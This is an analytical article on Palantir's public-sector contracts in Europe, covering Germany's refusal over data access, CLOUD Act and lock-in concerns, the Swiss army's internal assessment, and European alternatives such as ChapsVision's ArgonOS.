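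Britain has a larger commitment. In September 2025 its defense ministry announced a partnership with Palantir that identified opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years, though that figure was a ceiling, not a signed order. In December 2025 the ministry awarded Palantir a three-year contract worth £240.6 million, again without a competition. This followed a £75 million agreement from 2022, so the ministry chose to pay considerably more after three years of using the software. A repeat purchase is better evidence of satisfaction than a first one, although the cost of switching suppliers can also keep a customer from leaving.

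### Germany's refusal

Handelsblatt's December 2025 interview with Karp, *Nobody talks about Germany anymore*, reported that the Bundeswehr was set to follow NATO in adopting Maven. But in an interview the newspaper published on 28 April 2026, Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who leads the Bundeswehr's cyber command, ruled out contracts with Palantir for the time being, saying, "I don't see that happening at all at the moment."

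Daum gave a narrow reason for refusing. The military was interested in what the software could do, but it was "simply inconceivable at the moment to grant industry staff access to the national database" (Burger, 2026, *Germany's military shuns Palantir for now, cyber chief tells Handelsblatt*). He didn't say the software was bad, and he twice limited his refusal with "at the moment". osna.fm's *German Military Rejects Palantir, Pivots to Domestic and European Tech* reports that Daum acknowledged Palantir's "superior" capabilities, but the words Burger quotes express only interest.

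Karp replied in the Bild interview two weeks later. "Every serious battlefield in the world uses parts of Palantir," he said. "There's a reason for that." He said that Germany and other large countries should have autonomous systems, but that he didn't understand how Germany believed it could get by with its attitude. He also said that much of the German debate sounded like talk about witchcraft, a remark that DW's *German intelligence offices snub US-owned Palantir software* (2026) also reported. A German defense ministry spokesperson declined to argue, saying that Daum's statements "speak for themselves".

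The battlefield claim is true of the best-known cases if it means that at least one side uses some Palantir software. Ukraine's defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said the company's technology helps Ukraine analyse air attacks, process intelligence with AI, and plan strikes deep inside Russia, according to Meduza's *Palantir CEO visits Kyiv* (2026). But Karp's reply is about whether the software works, so it doesn't answer Daum's objection about who would have access to the data.

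Karp gave a better answer to Daum elsewhere in the interview. He said Ukrainians had written almost all the code they use for air defense and targeting, that they controlled it, and that Palantir had no access and couldn't stop them. If so, an army can use Palantir's products without letting the company see its data, and the Polish ministry says it has secured this too. This is the strongest argument against the German refusal, because it suggests Daum could have the functions he wants on terms he could accept.

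If Ukrainians wrote almost all of the targeting code, that also weakens Karp's case, because their success is partly evidence of what good local programmers can do. It is hard to say how much of that success an army would get by buying Palantir's software alone. The arrangement also requires many skilled programmers in the military or working closely with it. Palantir engineers have helped develop MSS NATO alongside the alliance's own data engineers and programmers. This shows that Daum was worried about a normal way of working with the software, though it doesn't mean that Palantir's engineers can read operational secrets. The public statements don't make clear whether Palantir offered the Bundeswehr the Polish terms, or whether Daum would consider them strict enough.

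Germany refused Palantir but is still pursuing the technology. By September 2026 the Bundeswehr was reviewing 30 AI tools, most of them from German companies, according to Prothom Alo's *German military evaluating 30 AI tool for introduction from 2027*. Daum expected a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and full use in 2028. German officers in NATO posts already work with Maven. One of them, General Markus Laubenthal, was SHAPE's chief of staff when NATO bought it and said it "adds a true operational value".

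Karp's charge that Germany is moving slowly has some force, because its planned date for full use is about three years after NATO signed for Maven, although NATO was still installing the system a year after signing. The purchases don't show that Germany is unready because it lacks Palantir's software. Showing that would take an exercise in which German headquarters performed clearly worse than comparable ones with Maven, and even then a European product might still close the gap. If war came before 2028, though, a good prototype would be of limited use, and Daum would have to show that keeping industry staff away from the data had justified the delay.

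## Dependence on an American supplier and the search for European alternatives

Vice Admiral Daum objected over who might see German data, and Karp answered that his software works in battle. They were arguing from different ideas of sovereignty. For Palantir's European critics, it means control: a state decides who sees its records, can keep its systems running when the supplier or the supplier's government objects, and can afford to change supplier. In Karp's argument, sovereignty is the ability to defend oneself, so a ministry with full control of poor software would still lack it.

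Both ideas make sense, and they conflict only when the best software comes from abroad. A government then has to judge whether a war before a European product is ready is more likely than a serious break with Washington. Poland, which had Russian missiles falling on its territory, bought from Palantir. *‘A new kind of power’* (Brommersma and Cadwalladr, 2026) reports that Denmark was in advanced talks on a major purchase but dropped it after President Trump's threats against Greenland. Neither decision looks stupid or cowardly given what each government had to fear.

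### Karp's case to Mathias Döpfner

Karp made his case at length in July 2026, in a conversation at his Idaho house with Mathias Döpfner, the chief executive of Axel Springer. Döpfner was a friendly interviewer. He has known Karp since 2003, runs a company whose board Karp once sat on, and described Palantir as "obviously just on the side of democracies", according to CEOInterviews.AI's transcript (2026).

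Karp's main technical argument was about what he calls an application layer, software that sits between an organisation's data and the AI models it uses, and controls which data each model and user can access. Without one, he argued, a European manufacturer that uses an outside language model risks handing its know-how to the model's provider. He said Palantir had the only such layer that works at industrial scale. In his view, the "technically illiterate bureaucrats" who keep Palantir out to protect people's data were therefore leaving that data exposed.

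The danger Karp describes is real, and access controls reduce it, but his remedy for depending on American model companies is to depend on another American company, Palantir. For some uses, an organisation can take the simpler precaution of running a model with downloadable weights on its own servers, so no outside provider receives the data. It would still need software to manage access, though not necessarily Palantir's.

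He also told Döpfner that Palantir's products had stopped "hundreds and hundreds of terror attacks", and that Europeans were secure enough to attack the company because its products had worked so well. That summer he told shareholders that "clandestine institutions" in Europe would face rampant terrorism without Palantir.

Outsiders can't check this claim, because Karp named no cases, intelligence services seldom explain how they found a plot, and Palantir doesn't disclose its European clients. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted 19 foiled attacks in the Union in 2024. At that rate, EU police and intelligence services would have foiled about 340 attacks since Palantir released Gotham in 2008. The yearly numbers vary a lot and leave out plots that the police broke up early, and Karp may have been counting attacks worldwide. Still, if he meant Europe, his figure would mean that Palantir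 accounted for a very large share of the foiled attacks. It is also unclear what "stopped" means, since software that finds a suspect's phone number in an old file may have been decisive or may only have saved an analyst a few hours.

Karp said Europe was "not a relevant market for Palantir except for that I care". Yet the contracts that Brommersma and Cadwalladr describe are worth a substantial €1.4 billion, and the company does business with national governments in at least 11 European countries. American sales alone, however, reached $1.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Warum alle Palantir hassen* (2026), an Economist article published in German by News.at. Palantir thus earns roughly as much in America in three months as all those European contracts are worth over their whole terms, so Karp probably doesn't need Europe.

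### Can Washington reach the data?

Critics make four arguments against dependence: American law may reach the data, Washington may cut off access, leaving becomes expensive, and Palantir's politics make it a poor partner. The legal argument usually rests on the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities with a valid legal order demand data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. Congress passed the act during a dispute over whether Microsoft had to hand over emails stored in Ireland.

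ai-monitor notes that the duty applies only under certain conditions, and these matter a good deal. The order has to come from a legal process, usually in a criminal case. Palantir would have to count as a communications or remote computing provider for the service in question. It would also have to control the data. If Palantir hosts a police force's records, or its engineers hold administrator rights, it plausibly does. If the software runs on the ministry's closed network and only the ministry holds the encryption keys, Palantir has little to hand over.

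Palantir usually replies that it sells software and its customers control their data. That answer is good for a closed system but weaker for a hosted one. The Polish parliamentarian Franciszek Sterczewski compared giving Palantir access to giving another state the keys to the house, according to Gazeta.pl's *Poważne obawy ws. współpracy MON z Palantirem*. The Polish defense ministry says it retains control over access.

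A closed system doesn't remove every risk. American intelligence agencies have powers beyond the CLOUD Act, and a customer that installs updates it can't inspect has to trust whoever wrote them.

### Can Washington cut off access?

In March 2025 the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week and suspended its access to some commercial satellite images. European defense ministries almost certainly noticed that Washington had restricted a partner's access during a war. ai-monitor lists export rules and licences among the ways Washington could put pressure on a country that uses American software.

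Palantir responds that customers can run its software without the company's help. Karp has said this of Ukraine, and Poland says Palantir can't switch off the Polish system remotely. This protects against a sudden shutdown but much less against a gradual decline. An army cut off from updates would keep its map and records, but security holes would stay open and its image-recognition models would fall behind the enemy's newest decoys. How long the system stayed useful would depend on how many of the army's own programmers could maintain it.

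More broadly, Karp told Döpfner that western Europe should ally with America, the other English-speaking intelligence partners, Israel, Japan and Korea. Most European governments would also like such an alliance, but the Danish decision came from doubt about whether Washington still wanted one.

### The cost of leaving

Police forces have old, tangled computer systems and are under pressure to analyse more data faster. A finished platform lets them modernise quickly. Esposito and Egbert (2026), in *Palantir und digitale Souveränität*, argue that this makes it attractive, but that adopting it can tie the police to one supplier and to the structures that grow up around its technology.

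Suppose moving to a rival would cost a ministry €100 million in data conversion, retraining and running two systems at once. Over a five-year contract, the current supplier could charge up to €20 million a year more than an equally good rival before switching would save the ministry money. Even if the supplier never raises its price, the ministry has lost most of its bargaining power.

Palantir says that customers own their data and can export it in open formats. This makes it easier to switch to another product, but after a police force exports its arrest reports and phone records, several thousand officers would still be used to the old one. The force may also need to rebuild the links, access rules and working procedures built on top of those records.

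Buying from a European supplier doesn't solve this problem either. In *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates*, Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026) argue that such software quickly becomes indispensable and that the sovereignty problem arises whatever country the supplier comes from. They also worry that proprietary systems change police work from within by removing bureaucratic delays, some of which act as checks on state power. For example, an officer who has to request a file from another department can be asked to justify the request. A French product that made the request unnecessary would remove the same check.

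### The company's politics

*It's the Oligarchy, Stupid!* (Coenen and Pfeffer, 2026) argues that the most urgent problem is that algorithmic power now serves the anti-democratic project of a new technology oligarchy, which the usual debate about data protection, discrimination and the quality of algorithms misses, though that debate is important. Critics point to Palantir's closeness to the White House and to its co-founder Peter Thiel, who has written that he no longer believes freedom and democracy are compatible.

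Karp told Döpfner that he was "a classic progressive", that he would not vote for the far-right party AfD, and that Germans had misunderstood Thiel. He then argued that this shouldn't matter. He said that he reads Mao without agreeing with him, and that Germany should ask whether it can get by without learning from Thiel.

That argument works for reading Thiel but not for signing a software contract, because a buyer relies on its supplier for security updates in a way that a reader doesn't rely on an author. A supplier's politics matter to a buyer when they affect how the supplier would behave under pressure from its own government, and Karp has been open about whose side he is on. His position is reassuring to a NATO member as long as the allies agree.

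Palantir's head for Britain and Europe says that backing Ukraine has become controversial in the United States, while supporting Israel draws a backlash in Europe (Mukhina, 2026, *$400 billion US tech giant helping Ukraine is now facing backlash*). This suggests that some of the hostility to Palantir has little to do with its software. But governments answer to voters, so a supplier that voters dislike is a risk to a long project even if the voters are wrong.

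### The Swiss army's assessment

In an internal assessment from December 2024, which the magazine Republik made public a year later, Swiss army specialists warned that using Palantir's software might give the American government and its intelligence services access to sensitive data. They thought it technically impossible to prevent data from leaking out of the system. They also expected the army to depend on Palantir's specialists, which raised doubts about how freely it could act in a crisis, and they recommended considering alternatives.

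The claim about leaks is the hardest to judge. A closed network blocks the usual route for leaks, which is software sending data to its supplier over the internet. Data can still leave in an error report that a technician sends to the supplier, on a support engineer's laptop, or through a hidden function in an update. An army can inspect and restrict each of these routes, but it can't prove that it has closed them all. The same is true of nearly all complex software that a buyer didn't write, so the Swiss warning gives little indication of how likely a leak is. A German or French supplier would pose the same technical risk, but would be under a different government's jurisdiction.

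If only Palantir's engineers can repair the system, they may be less able or willing to come when the army most needs them.

Switzerland also had less to gain than Poland because, as a neutral country outside NATO, it had less need to connect with NATO's version of Maven. It still depends on the United States in other ways, since it has ordered F-35 fighter jets that need American software and spare parts. The assessment is a good list of questions for any buyer, but a NATO army could accept every point in it and still reasonably decide to buy.

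Palantir contested the coverage in court. In June 2026 the commercial court in Zurich rejected 22 of the 23 replies that the company and its Swiss subsidiary wanted the magazine to publish, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Firma Petera Thiela przegrała w sądzie. Sprawa dotyczyła relacji ze szwajcarskim rządem* (2026). A Swiss right-of-reply case decides whether a publication must print a response, so the ruling doesn't establish whether the army's technical judgement was correct.

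### Police, intelligence and health contracts

Most of Palantir's known public-sector business in Europe is British. Brommersma and Cadwalladr put its contracts with the British state at nearly £1 billion, which would be most of the European total if that total includes Britain. Several of Palantir's civilian and intelligence customers are now reconsidering.

| Buyer | Purpose | Value | Status in late 2026 |
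|---|---|---|---|
| France's domestic intelligence service | Counter-terrorism analysis | Not public | France has chosen ChapsVision as the replacement |
| Baden-Württemberg police | Searching police databases together | About €25m over five years | Signed in 2025 after years of German dispute over such software |
| NHS England | Federated Data Platform, which links hospital data | Up to £330m over seven years | Up for renewal; government considering British suppliers |
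| London's Metropolitan Police | Police data analysis | £50m | City Hall blocked the contract |
| Spanish government | Its only Palantir contract | – | Government declining to renew |

Palantir went to the High Court over the London decision, claiming that City Hall had broken its own rules. The two sides have since settled, with Palantir paying its own legal costs.

In Germany the dispute is as much about police powers as about who supplies the software. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that laws on automated police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg were unconstitutional. Hesse used Palantir's software. The court treated the analysis itself as an intrusion because combining records collected for different purposes can reveal new information about people, including witnesses and victims. It found that the laws allowed this analysis on too little evidence of danger.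 The court didn't ban the technique or the supplier, and a European replacement has to meet the same limits.

Baden-Württemberg's coalition of Greens and Christian Democrats almost collapsed over the project, according to Handelsblatt's *Nobody talks about Germany anymore*.

The evidence that Palantir's software helps is mostly indirect. NHS England credits its platform with extra operations and quicker discharges, but hospitals that adopt new software often reorganise their work at the same time, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two. France's repeated renewals may be stronger evidence. Its domestic intelligence service began using Palantir after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and has kept renewing the contract, most recently in December 2025 for three more years, although French governments had long wanted a national product. These renewals, like the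 British defense ministry's repeat purchase, may reflect satisfaction, the cost of switching, or both.

### What the European alternatives amount to

France has gone furthest in seeking an alternative to Palantir. In 2026 it chose to replace Palantir with ArgonOS, a data analysis platform from the French company ChapsVision. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu justified the choice by saying that France can't rely on tools developed by foreign powers, according to Punto Informatico's *Karp (Palantir): in Ue siamo mezzi idioti e abbiamo bisogno di lui*. Vorkul (2026), in *Palantir is really toxic*, counts this decision and the Swiss one as signs that Palantir's European business is going badly.

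ArgonOS is further along than other European projects because it exists and has won a demanding customer. But its selection doesn't prove that an intelligence service can rely on it. French analysts will be able to judge that once they use it for their daily work and can compare it with what they had before. Even then, software for finding terrorists in files and phone records may not suit an army that has to follow vehicles on a battlefield.

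Germany has mostly plans for alternatives. WirtschaftsWoche reports that the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall and Deutsche Telekom are planning one. Although ai-monitor cites this report as proof that Europe already has more than one alternative, the German one is still only a plan. Harici's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp criticizes Germany over reluctance to award military contracts* reports that digital minister Karsten Wildberger told Politico he wanted a European alternative in the long term. The Bundeswehr's own prototype is due in 2027.

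Palantir's lead comes as much from its experience with customers as from its software. It has spent two decades connecting that software to customers' old databases, and its engineers have learned what analysts and officers need by sitting next to them. According to ipress.ua's summary of Politico's reporting, European governments find the company nearly irreplaceable because of this long work with clients and its better technology. A rival can hire programmers in a few months but can't get that experience without customers. Europe's governments could help by giving several European firms real work, though they would have to accept worse software for a while. Splitting the orders among national favourites would make it harder for any of the firms to catch up.

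Some senior European officials do not want to push Palantir out. Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defense commissioner, called it "a great company" in September 2026, according to Euronews' *Kubilius* (2026).

Karp has a plan for a European technology industry. He told Döpfner that nothing would work until the German chancellor declared an AI crisis. He said Germany should then create a special economic zone with looser employment rules for software engineers and give a leading role to someone like Thiel or Tobi Lütke, the German-born founder of Shopify. The plan would address Europe's weakness in building AI, but it would take years.

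### The remarks in Warsaw

On 27 November 2026, the day Poland signed for Maven, Karp spoke to European journalists in Warsaw. According to the German reports that ai-monitor quotes, he called officials "half-idiots or cowards", the state of German technology an "unmitigated disaster", and doing without Palantir's software "negligent". The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung took its headline from his remark that Palantir can't invest when the person across the table is a half-idiot.

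Karp also argued that Europe isn't ready to do without Palantir, so it should sign a temporary agreement, learn how the work is done and use the time to develop its own alternative. This proposal got less attention than his insults. It is the most reasonable version of his case, because he accepts European control as a goal and disputes only the timing.

Press reaction was mostly scornful. Punto Informatico remarked that Karp's half-idiots were only the leaders who didn't write him a cheque, and ai-monitor called his remarks ridiculously blatant self-promotion, but neither addressed his offer. Oren took the dispute more seriously, treating it as one over who controls the systems that European armies increasingly depend on.

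Whether a temporary agreement stays temporary depends on its terms. France took about ten years to go from its first Palantir contract to choosing a replacement. A government that wanted to take Karp at his word could ask for a fixed end date, a tested export of its data and working procedures every year, and training for its own engineers. It would also have to fund a European competitor from the day it signed.
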